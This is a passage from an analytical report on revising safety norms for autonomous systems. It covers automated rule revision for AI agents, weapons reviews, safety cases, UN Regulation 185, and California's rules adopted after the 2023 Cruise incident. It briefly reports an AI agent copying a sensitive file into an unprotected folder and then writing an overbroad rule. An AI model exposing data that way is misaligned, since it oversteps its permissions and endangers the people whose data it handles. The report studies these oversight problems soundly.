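Similar methods now revise rules for AI agents. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts, such as a ban on destructive file commands. Its program finds runs that the rules wrongly block or wrongly allow, identifies facts that distinguish them, and proposes an edit, such as an exception for temporary files. In a test on 291 runs by agents that execute code or control robots, the revised rules scored 0.98 and 0.93 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only when the rules block every unsafe run and no safe ones.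 People can read the revised rules, so a norm-setter could reject an edit that fits the data for a bad reason, such as an exemption based on the day of the week.

### Changing one rule among many

The drone norm was considered on its own, but most norms belong to a code whose rules affect one another. Dell'Anna and colleagues also tested pairs of norms, one for speed and one for the distance between vehicles. Under the original pair, an average of 690 acceptable journeys and 688 unacceptable ones in each simulation complied with both norms. Revising each norm separately reduced these figures to 641 and 207, while choosing the two revisions together resulted in 695 and 355. Which revised pair is better depends on whether it is worse to forbid an acceptable journey or to allow an unacceptable one.

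Logicians ask how to change a code while disturbing as little of it as possible. They use AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed it in the 1980s. To add a statement that conflicts with existing ones, a person first removes enough of the old statements to resolve the conflict, then adds the new one.

Applying this to laws does not always give a single answer. In *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) imagine a code with two rules: Brasília is the capital of Brazil, and the federal administration must be in the capital. A new rule then places the administration in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is consistent with either old rule alone, but it contradicts the two together. The legislature could keep the rule about Brasília, keep the rule about the capital, or drop both. Preferring the smallest change rules out dropping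 both, but someone still has to choose which one to keep.

Adding an exception to a norm can be a smaller change than redefining one of its terms. When courts in several countries considered whether the police could read messages on a phone they had seized, some argued about whether stored messages count as communication or as property. Maranhão and colleagues point out that other rules also depend on these definitions. The US Supreme Court instead made an exception for the digital content of phones in a 2014 case about searches during an arrest. If the drone planners declared that an emergency flight does not count as being "over the town", they would also affect any norm about noise or cameras that uses the same phrase. Exempting emergencies from the height norm would not affect those other norms.

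The wording of a code can matter later even when it makes no immediate difference. Suppose one code sets a minimum altitude of 100 m over built-up areas and defines the town as built-up. A second code contains the same two rules and also states that drones must stay above 100 m over the town. The two codes have the same effect for now. If the ministry later lowers the minimum for built-up areas to 80 m, drones may descend to 80 m over the town under the first code, but must still stay above 100 m under the second. Anyone revising a norm therefore has to look for copies of it in manuals and software.

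Even removing a rule and putting it back can cause problems. *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) applies AGM theory to "if this, then that" rules instead of statements, and finds that the theory's basic principles for removal are consistent only under some logics for such rules. One of these principles, recovery, requires that removing something from a code and then restoring it brings back the whole original code.

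Suppose a rule bans drones from flying below 100 m, and the ministry lifts the ban over water. The remaining rule covers only drones that are not over water. If the ministry later restores the ban over water, the code has one rule for water and one for everywhere else. A person would conclude that the ban applies everywhere again, but a program using the simplest logic that Boella and colleagues consider can't combine the two cases. If a drone loses its GPS signal and can't determine whether it is over water, neither new rule would apply, although the original rule would have forbidden it to fly below 100 m. A stronger logic that allows reasoning by cases solves the problem.

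### How many clean trials are enough

A norm that fits the old records still has to work in use. The easiest test is to apply it to records not used to write it, including those of uneventful flights, and count how many acceptable flights it would forbid. The motorway results show why this is not enough. The system also has to operate under the new norm, first in simulation and then in limited trials, while somebody counts the failures.

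Suppose there are none. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. To show with this confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, its operator needs about 30,000 clean encounters. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

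| Failure rate to beat | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

A fleet of driverless cars that met 100 stopped school buses a day would need 300 days to reach 30,000 encounters. If cars following the old norm failed once in 100 encounters, three days without a failure would be enough to show an improvement. The lower the failure rate the operator has to beat, the longer the test has to run.

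The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of later use. Thirty thousand encounters with the same bus on the same street would be weak evidence about other streets. Simulation can produce enough trials quickly, but it only covers causes of failure that its designers included. A simulation of Waymo's driving software alone, for example, would have missed the wrong answer from the remote worker in Michigan. Changing the software weakens the case for counting earlier trials, because the new version may fail in new ways. Operators can keep counting after deployment with safety performance indicators, which are measures with a limit set in advance.

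### How a revision can go wrong

Reviews often follow a single dramatic event, and a rule based on one event is especially prone to overfitting. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent writes a new rule after each incident. In the paper's example, an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The agent then deletes the copy and writes a rule that blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. This rule would also block harmless copies and miss sensitive files stored elsewhere. After one incident, the agent has no examples of acceptable copying to show where the ban should end.

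Xiao and colleagues report that the rules prevented similar incidents in more than 95% of cases. An organisation deciding whether to adopt such rules would also need to know how many harmless tasks they stop, because a rule that blocked all copying would prevent every incident of this kind.

*LiSA* (2026) describes another method, in which a language model turns reported failures into rules. The model is instructed to leave out names and wording specific to the case, and to mark each rule as a general policy or a local exception. This should prevent rules that apply to only one file name. But a single failure gives the model or a human reviewer little evidence for deciding whether the lesson is a policy or an exception.

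Hindsight bias affects the labels. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about little-known historical events and estimate the probability of several possible outcomes. People who had been told that an outcome occurred rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know. A reviewer who knows that a drone flight at 110 m led to a complaint may think the planners should have expected it, and label the flight unacceptable. The same reviewer might accept an identical flight that nobody noticed. The records would then contain two identical flights with opposite labels, and no norm can fit both.

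As a safeguard, reviewers can label flights before they learn the outcomes, with the incident flight mixed in among ordinary ones. They should then look at the outcomes, because an accident can reveal a danger that nobody knew about. If a label changes, the reviewers can ask whether they have learned something about the danger or only that this flight was unlucky.

A revision can also make a norm too loose. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for this. Engineers and managers examined the damage, decided that it was within a safety margin, and continued the flights. They came to see damage that had once been a warning as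 normal, which Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. She argued that they were largely following their organisation's rules as they came to accept more risk.

The shuttle had flown 24 times before the disaster without losing a crew. If the flights are treated as independent trials, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 12% on the rate of loss, so this record was weak evidence of safety. A count of lost crews also left out the damaged seals, which were direct evidence of danger.

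Automated revision could repeat this mistake faster. Ma and colleagues propose using labels from people who approve or reject an agent's borderline actions. If users get into the habit of approving everything, dangerous actions will be labeled safe. The program will then relax the rules that block those actions, and the revised rules will score well because the same labels determine the score.

Some norms are too strict, and loosening them can be right. Suppose that drones often descend to 95 m over the town without complaints, and planners propose lowering the minimum height from 100 m to 90 m. They should first find out why it was set at 100 m. If that limit included a 10 m margin for errors in measuring height, the proposal would use up the whole margin. Evidence that the drones now measure height more accurately would then support the change much better than a lack of complaints. If planners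 lower the limit without that evidence, the drones may drift below 90 m as well, and planners may propose 80 m. Each step is small compared with the previous limit, so planners should compare every proposal with the original limit and the reason for it.

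## Making the next deployment depend on the revision

Planners may write and test a better height limit for drones, yet the drones may still take off under the old one because no rule makes the unit that flies them wait. Such a rule, called a gate, forbids the next deployment until a named person or body has dealt with a finding and recorded how. Dealing with it may mean changing a norm, repairing the system, or explaining why neither is necessary.

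Delay hurts companies if their next deployment must wait for a revised rule, but not if the regulator only has a duty to reply. When NHTSA gave the NTSB an unacceptable answer about test vehicles, companies kept testing and lost nothing while the question stayed open. If new tests had depended on a better answer, the companies would have had a strong reason to press for one.

The effect of requiring approval before deployment depends heavily on what triggers the requirement. If every change needs approval, leaving a known fault alone is quicker than fixing it. Waymo's safety committee approved the school bus update on 30 October 2025, and the whole fleet had it 18 days later. If a regulator had taken 90 days to approve the change, the faulty software would have stayed in use until late January, unless the regulator had also taken the cars off the road.

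If a finding blocks the next deployment, the operator has a reason to finish the repair quickly, but also a reason to keep the finding out of the record, just as a fine discourages a company from reporting its own faults. The deployment checks that states have set up for weapons are mostly triggered by changes.

### Legal review of new weapons

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This wording suits autonomous weapons, which may be lawful against warships on the open sea and unlawful in a town. Reviewers can limit their approval of such a weapon to use against warships on the open sea.

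The article leaves each state to design its own review procedure. Verdiesen, drawing on 2017 work by Verbruggen and Boulanin, names nine countries that have one: the United States, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. There may be others, but more than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined and reviews its weapons under its own policy. In the Netherlands, an advisory commission follows a three-step process in which a working group carries out the review.

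Verdiesen proposes that these committees receive the findings of parliaments, courts, auditors and professional bodies. This would make each committee a gate, as in the invented case of the armed drone. One advantage is that these committees already have a say before deployment in the countries that have them.

States mostly hold these reviews when a weapon is new. Verdiesen argues that autonomous weapons need them more often because the weapons make decisions themselves, and leaves the interval between reviews to whoever designs an international standard. If reviews happen at a fixed interval of one year, a finding that arrives at a random time waits six months on average, and a drone that flies every day would make about 180 flights in the meantime. Holding a review after each serious finding avoids this delay, but somebody has to define "serious" beforehand.

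### When an American weapon needs a new review

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, contains detailed rules on when to review a weapon again. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding (putting it into operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

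Besides checking the legal review, these officials must verify before fielding that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To prepare for later findings, they must also verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could contribute to failures, and that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operation.

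Once the weapon is in service, the response depends on what has happened:

| Event | Response under the directive |
|---|---|
| The algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved and fall outside the approval | New senior review before formal development and again before fielding |
| Any other change after initial operational testing | Tests to ensure that critical safety features still work as well as before |
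| The weapon can enter a new operating state | Additional tests of its behaviour in that state |
| The surroundings change but the weapon does not | Monitoring to decide whether it needs more tests |
| A review finds that the approved requirements were wrong from the start | No new senior review unless one of the changes in the first row follows |

The first row contains a useful safeguard against gradual change. Suppose officials approve a weapon that searches an area of 100 square kilometres, and each of eight updates enlarges the area by 10%. The last version searches 214 square kilometres. Because the directive measures change against the version that officials approved, not the previous version, the eighth update counts as more than a doubling rather than a 10% increase.

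But "substantially" has no numerical threshold. The military department that owns the weapon has to submit it for review, and if the department asks, a working group of officials advises on whether a review is necessary. The organisation that wants to use the weapon is therefore the first to judge whether it has changed enough to need a review.

The last row matters most for the feedback link. The armed drone's rule for averaging confidence scores was there from the beginning. If nobody changes it, the weapon stays within its approval, and further tests would show the software doing exactly what the requirement specifies. If the supplier replaces the average with a threshold for each person, the weapon becomes more cautious, and officials could reasonably treat it as still within the old approval. Either way, the people who approved the average might never have to reconsider it.

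Semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, are exempt from the senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends a weapon to function, so a weapon technically able to choose its own targets may qualify if the department doesn't intend it to do so. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

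The directive did not change in 2025. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* gives January 2023 as its last update. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December.

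The yearly review would offer a way to feed findings back into the norm itself, since it reopens the rules for all autonomous weapons. Its stated purpose is to keep up with the capabilities of AI, and the order does not mention findings from past use, but a fixed date would give anyone with such a finding an occasion to present it. The department could keep fielding weapons during the review, so the next deployment would not have to wait for revised rules.

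The new version could also weaken the existing gates. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing but also tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement (Gallego, 2026). Officials were already hurrying to meet the deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

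### Problems with using weapons reviews as the gate

A legal review leaves open some questions that a norm-setter has to answer. The law sets no confidence threshold for identifying a target, so reviewers who ask only whether a weapon is lawful might approve a threshold of 95% as readily as one of 99%, although the lower threshold allows five times the risk of a mistake. They may not review a surveillance drone that films a hospital courtyard at all, since the American directive, for instance, excludes unarmed platforms.

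The American procedure also suggests a reply, because it adds other criteria to the legal ones. The officials consider the risk to people and things that are not targets, and check the weapon against the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is to minimise unintended bias. But every member of the working group must be a federal employee or a member of the armed forces on active duty, so the citizens' groups and non-governmental organisations that Verdiesen wants to take part cannot be members.

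People also disagree about what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. Under the directive's 2023 text, reviewers who traced civilian deaths to a computer-generated list of targets might have no weapons committee to report to if a person had approved each strike.

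Secrecy makes it hard to know whether any finding has reached a committee. When DefenseScoop asked about specific weapons for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on reviews of particular systems. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published account of how a weapon misidentifies people could help an enemy deceive it. But a state could publish how many reviews it held each year, and how many followed a finding, without naming any weapon. It could also let a parliamentary committee read the full reports in private.

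Few states have a review procedure, and that is harder to remedy. An international standard would help a government that wants to hold reviews but doesn't know how, though not one that is unwilling. A country that buys its weapons abroad could at least require the seller to pass on later findings and the results of any new review.

Software updates pose a more technical difficulty. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat rapid change in battlefield technology as a familiar problem for militaries. A weapon updated every two weeks might never count as new, yet after five years it could have little in common with the version that lawyers approved. Treating every update as a new weapon would overwhelm the committee, because ten such weapons would need 260 reviews a year, about one every working day.

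Several rules already take a middle course. The American directive requires a legal review when a department intends to modify an autonomous weapon, and the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews also covers weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. A continuing review would go further. The review committee would approve the weapon within stated limits, such as a maximum rate of mistaken identifications. Engineers could change the software freely as long as the weapon stayed within those limits. Somebody would keep measuring whether it did, and a breach would send the weapon back to the review committee.

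This would spare the committee most of the 260 reviews, and it would let a finding block the next deployment even if nobody had changed the weapon. It works only for measurable limits, and mistaken identifications are difficult to count after an attack when the dead can't be identified. Road vehicles are easier to observe, and engineers have worked out the method for them in more detail.

### Tying a measurement to a claim

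A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe around school buses", and divides it into narrower claims until each can be supported directly by evidence. If a narrow claim proves false, the broader claims that depend on it lose their support.

Developers who follow UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, are expected to keep this argument up to date after deployment. Koopman, the standard's principal author, developed the idea of the safety performance indicator for this purpose. An indicator consists of a measurement, a threshold and the claim that the threshold tests. General performance figures, such as the average distance between crashes, can look good while a particular claim is false. When a measurement breaches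 its threshold, developers can see which claim has failed, even if nobody has been hurt.

A safety case for school buses might contain these claims:

| Claim | Indicator | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped school bus with active signals | Missed buses per 10,000 encounters | Cameras on the buses, because a car that misses a bus does not record the mistake |
| Once stopped, the car waits until the signals are off | Early departures per 10,000 stops | The car's own log |
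| Remote staff report correctly whether the signals are active | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | A second person who checks the recorded video |

The conflict between two software rules in autumn 2025 would have breached the second indicator, and the wrong answer from Michigan in January 2026 would have counted toward the third. Separate indicators would have shown that the two faults needed different remedies, which a single count of violations can hide.

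The table also shows why the operator's own data are not enough. If a log had recorded the remote worker's wrong answer on East Oltorf Street as fact, the pass would have appeared ordinary and lawful. The Austin school district could contradict that record because its buses had their own cameras.

Somebody also has to decide how many failures amount to a breach. Suppose the claim is that cars depart early no more than once in 10,000 stops. If the true rate is exactly that, the chance of at least one early departure in 10,000 stops is 63%, so one failure is little evidence against the claim. The chance of four or more is only about 2%.

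Waiting for four failures takes time, though. If the true rate is one in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate, the first failure comes after ten days on average and the fourth after 40. Acting on the first would save a month, but a fleet that only just met the claim would raise a false alarm about every 100 days. A sensible arrangement is to investigate the first failure and restrict the cars' operation after the fourth. But if the argument depends on software never sending a car past a bus it has recognised, a single case disproves it.

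After a breach, the developer has to restore the safety argument. It can repair the system, or restrict its use so that the argument no longer needs the failed claim, as keeping the cars off the road at school times would have done in Austin. It can also show that the measurement was wrong, or weaken the claim and argue that the system is still safe enough. Weakening the claim is the option most open to abuse. A company that raises its threshold after every breach will always have a valid safety case on paper, just as NASA's managers always found the damage to the shuttle's seals to be within their safety margin.

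Indicators can test only the claims a safety case makes. If the safety case did not mention remote staff, it would set no threshold for their answers. After every serious incident, reviewers should therefore also check whether the safety case omitted something. A breached indicator does not stop any cars by itself, because UL 4600 is voluntary and the developer usually writes both the claims and the thresholds. A safety case can control deployment only if an outside body can refuse or withdraw permission to operate.

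### The UN rules for automated driving

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, gave the safety case this role in June 2026, when it adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving. The regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The parallel text would apply to Waymo's cars in Texas only if the United States wrote it into its law.

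GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reproduces the official record of the drafting. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on three instruments than on tests with fixed pass marks:

- The safety management system is the company's organisation for finding and controlling risks. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it must cover the whole life of the automated driving system, and auditors must examine it.
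- The safety case sets out why the system can perform the whole task of driving safely. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on the parallel text, lists virtual, track and road tests as its evidence.
- In-service monitoring and reporting tells authorities how the vehicles perform after approval. The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data, so that the authorities have records to examine.

A car can pass every test on a fixed list and still fail in a situation that nobody included. Under this approach, the manufacturer must argue that the whole system is safe, so it has to account for that situation too. The weakness is that the manufacturer writes the argument, and an authority needs skilled staff to find what is missing from it. The draft guidance lets assessors use the manufacturer's claims to choose their own confirmatory tests, including tests outside the conditions the system was designed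 for.

The regulation combines the two norms that divided Waymo and the Austin school district. UN News reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that its manufacturer must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules. A system would not meet such a standard just by passing fewer stopped school buses than people do.

The guidance that accompanies the regulation comes close to making approval depend on fixing the fault. In May 2026, SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, proposed wording for collisions during a manufacturer's road tests or an authority's confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the manufacturer must analyse the root cause of any collision that involved the automated system. If the system helped cause the collision, the authority can't grant approval until the manufacturer shows how the final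 version addresses the causes. However, the guidance can only explain duties already in the regulation, not add new ones.

After approval, collisions go through in-service monitoring and reporting instead. The draft guidance contains templates for these reports and thresholds that define a "critical occurrence". Some thresholds depend on the triggers of the vehicles' crash recorders. Associations of vehicle manufacturers and parts suppliers warned that several of the triggers for lorries and buses, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. A crash trigger also can't detect a car that drives smoothly past a school bus without touching anything. Detecting that requires a threshold based on traffic rules or a complaint from a witness.

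SAE proposed that a reported performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows such a risk within the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. This protects manufacturers from having to withdraw a system over a trivial fault, but it leaves much open to dispute. A manufacturer in Waymo's position could point out that 24 illegal passes had injured nobody, and an authority could reply that severity should be judged by the harm of hitting a child.

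If the authority wins that argument, it can act under the 1958 agreement on which UN vehicle regulations rest. A country that finds that vehicles do not conform to their approval or to the regulation notifies the authority that approved them, and may prohibit their sale and use until the manufacturer has corrected the problem. Because the regulation requires freedom from unreasonable risk, an authority could find a breach even in cars that run exactly the software it approved. That would cover a case the American weapons directive omits, where nothing has changed but the original requirement was wrong. The authority would still have to be willing to reverse its own judgement or challenge another country's.

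The drafters had begun to plan revisions before the vote. A paper of 13 May 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists provisions that need amendment or improvement, including the requirements for the safety case and for in-service monitoring and reporting. It separately lists work on system updates and on how to carry out the monitoring in practice. The group asked for three more years to do this. Such a list is normal for a new regulation, and the first monitoring reports can inform the revisions. Until the revisions arrive, however, authorities will decide on deployments under rules whose two main parts, the safety case and monitoring, the drafters themselves consider unfinished. The first version also left out some subjects, including remote assistance, the part of Waymo's service that failed on East Oltorf Street.

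## How incidents change regulations

UN Regulation No. 185 is too new to have been revised after an incident, but California has already revised its rules for driverless cars this way. In 2023, incidents involving one company's cars exposed gaps in the state's rules, and the state adopted new rules in April 2026.

### Cruise in San Francisco

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test driverless cars or deploy them commercially. In 2023 it could suspend or revoke a permit, but it could not order a company to run fewer cars or avoid certain hours. The California Assembly Transportation Committee criticised this as an "all-or-nothing" approach in *AB 1777* (2024), its analysis of a bill on driverless cars.

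On 10 August 2023, another state agency allowed Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise to operate around the clock across San Francisco. The next day, nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and held up traffic in every direction, according to Mission Local (2023). Within a week, several other Cruise cars had boxed in a refuse lorry, and a fire engine with its lights and sirens on had hit a Cruise car at an intersection, injuring the car's passenger.

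The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet until the department had finished investigating and the company had taken corrective action. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The cut was voluntary, although the DMV pointed out that it could still suspend the permits. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of incidents each fault causes without fixing the faults themselves.

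The most serious incident came six weeks later, at about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October. The driver of another car hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over the pedestrian and stopped, but did not detect that anyone was underneath, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph.

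Cruise met the DMV the next day and showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that Cruise did not disclose that the car then moved again. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and that Cruise's omission had hindered the department's assessment of their safety.

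The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes this as a revocation, but the order was a suspension. Cruise could return once it showed it had corrected the deficiencies, but it never did. It stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024). It also paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine over its incomplete reports. By the end of 2024, General Motors had decided to stop funding the service, so the rules that Cruise's conduct helped prompt apply only to other companies.

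### The incidents behind the new powers

In 2024 the California legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777, by Phil Ting, a San Francisco member. The DMV released its own draft rules that August and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026. Most of the new powers can be matched to something that had gone wrong:

| New power or duty | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| The DMV can restrict a permit without suspending it | Cruise's voluntary fleet cut in August 2023 |
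| Companies must report cars that get stuck in traffic lanes | Stopped cars in 2021 and 2022, and a federal investigation of Cruise in December 2022 |
| Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer | Police did not know whether, or to whom, they could issue a ticket for a driverless car |
| Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and clear an area within two minutes of an official message | Cars that blocked emergency vehicles, including some on their way to a mass shooting in June 2023 |
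| Companies may apply to run heavy trucks | No incident; companies were already testing such trucks in other states |

The graded restrictions have the clearest history. Ting's bill originally proposed limits on area, hours, road type, speed and weather. In April 2024 the committee suggested adding a limit on the number of vehicles, which Cruise had already accepted. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* now lets the department reduce a company's fleet, operating area or operating hours, or require a person in the vehicle. Its old power was all-or-nothing and had seldom been worth using. The committee counts only two companies that the DMV had acted against, Cruise and Pony.ai. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider in 2021.

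The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) traces the requirement to report stuck cars to complaints from 2021 and 2022. Companies did not have to tell the DMV about these stops then, and San Francisco knew of them mainly from 911 calls. Companies must now submit quarterly reports on how long each car was stuck, what they tried before someone moved it by hand, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also say whether several of their cars were stuck at once, as happened in North Beach.

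Under the definition, a stop counts as an "immobilization" only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The committee cites the episode as an example of immobilization but notes that the cars eventually completed their trips. If they did so without a human driver, those stops would not appear in the new reports, however long they blocked the road.

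The notices of noncompliance changed most before becoming law. Ting first proposed that police issue ordinary traffic citations to manufacturers, and that a manufacturer fix any technical error within 60 days of a conviction. The state's Judicial Council objected that the courts' methods, such as suspending a licence or garnishing wages, did not suit companies. Mission Local reported in August 2024 that Ting also argued fines would become a cost of doing business. Evidence from Austin supports his argument, since $300 tickets did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses there.

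The final law replaced the citations with notices to the DMV and dropped the duty to fix the error. Under the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe and carries no set penalty. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the DMV relies on the manufacturer to forward it within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

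The DMV can then ask the company what caused the violation and what it has done to prevent another, and can suspend or restrict the permit if the company does not reply. The dropped clause would have required the company to make a repair after every conviction for a technical error, but under the adopted rule the DMV decides whether to pursue each notice.

The rules on evidence are less well suited to the Cruise crash of 2 October, where the crucial footage came after the collision. Companies with deployment permits must now send the DMV their full federal crash reports, and the DMV can demand more data, including video. But the rules specifically mention only data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and the recorder they require only has to store those 30 seconds. Officials could still ask for later footage, because the list of data is not exhaustive, but the rules do not require companies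 to keep it.

Other changes had little to do with incidents. The California DMV (2025) explained that companies were testing heavy trucks in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas while California was the only state that explicitly banned them. The new rules let companies apply to run vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, after 500,000 miles of testing with a driver and another 500,000 without one.

Every applicant must also submit a safety case, which the DMV evaluates. Covington, a law firm, contrasts this with the voluntary assessments that the federal regulator has encouraged for nearly a decade. California now does for its own roads much of what the NTSB asked the federal regulator to do after the Tempe crash, although nothing in the DMV's published reasons suggests that it was responding to the NTSB.

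### How a restriction begins and ends

The DMV ordinarily gives the company 30 days' notice before imposing a restriction. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and if it does, the restriction can't take effect until the DMV has ruled. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can impose the restriction immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

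To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the deficiencies that led to the restriction. The DMV must lift it once satisfied. The rules do not define "satisfied" with a failure rate or a number of trials, and they set no deadline for the DMV's decision.

If the DMV had followed the ordinary procedure and given 30 days' notice in mid-August 2023, Cruise's fleet cut would have begun in mid-September at the earliest, instead of immediately under the deal. The new power matters more when a company refuses to accept a restriction. The Austin school district, for example, could not compel Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school times. In California, the DMV could now order that restriction.

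A smaller fleet also takes longer to gather the evidence needed to restore it to full size. If the full fleet needs 300 days to complete 30,000 clean encounters with school buses, for example, half the fleet needs 600 days. The DMV could shorten the wait by accepting evidence from simulation or from cars with safety drivers, or by lifting the restriction in stages.

### Almost 31 months

California took almost 31 months from the crash to adopt the new rules:

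| Step | Date | Months after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 2 October 2023 | 0 |
| DMV suspends Cruise's permits | 24 October 2023 | 0.7 |
| Committee hearing on AB 1777 | 22 April 2024 | 6.7 |
| DMV releases draft rules | 30 August 2024 | 10.9 |
| DMV formally proposes rules | 25 April 2025 | 18.8 |
| DMV adopts rules | 28 April 2026 | 30.9 |
| Police can issue notices of noncompliance | 1 July 2026 | 33.0 |

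When to start measuring the delay depends on the rule. For the rule on reports of stuck cars, the delay was more than 40 months, counted from when the federal investigation opened in December 2022. For the rule on heavy trucks, the delay should not be counted from a crash.

A simple formula estimates what such a delay costs:

*expected repeats = failure rate × monthly exposure × months of delay*

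Suppose a fault causes one incident in every two million miles and the affected cars drive one million miles a month. These figures are invented and do not describe Cruise. The fault then causes half an incident a month, or 15.5 in 31 months. Interim measures change this total a great deal:

| What happens during the 31 months | Expected repeats |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 15.5 |
| The company halves its fleet from the start | 7.8 |
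| After one month, a repair removes 90% of the risk | 2.0 |
| The regulator stops the cars after 22 days | 0.4 |
| Nothing changes, except that mileage grows by 5% a month | 35.4 |

The last row shows why delay is especially harmful when a technology is spreading. The fault is no more frequent per mile, but the cars drive about 71 million miles instead of 31 million before the rule arrives.

The formula includes all repeats, even those the new rule would not have prevented. If the rule would stop only one incident in five, about three of the 15.5 repeats expected during a delay would be avoidable. A rule about reporting may prevent none directly, because somebody still has to act on the reports.

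Cruise's case resembled the fourth row. The suspension came after 22 days, and the company then stopped operating its driverless cars everywhere, so they could not drag anyone else while the slow rulemaking continued.

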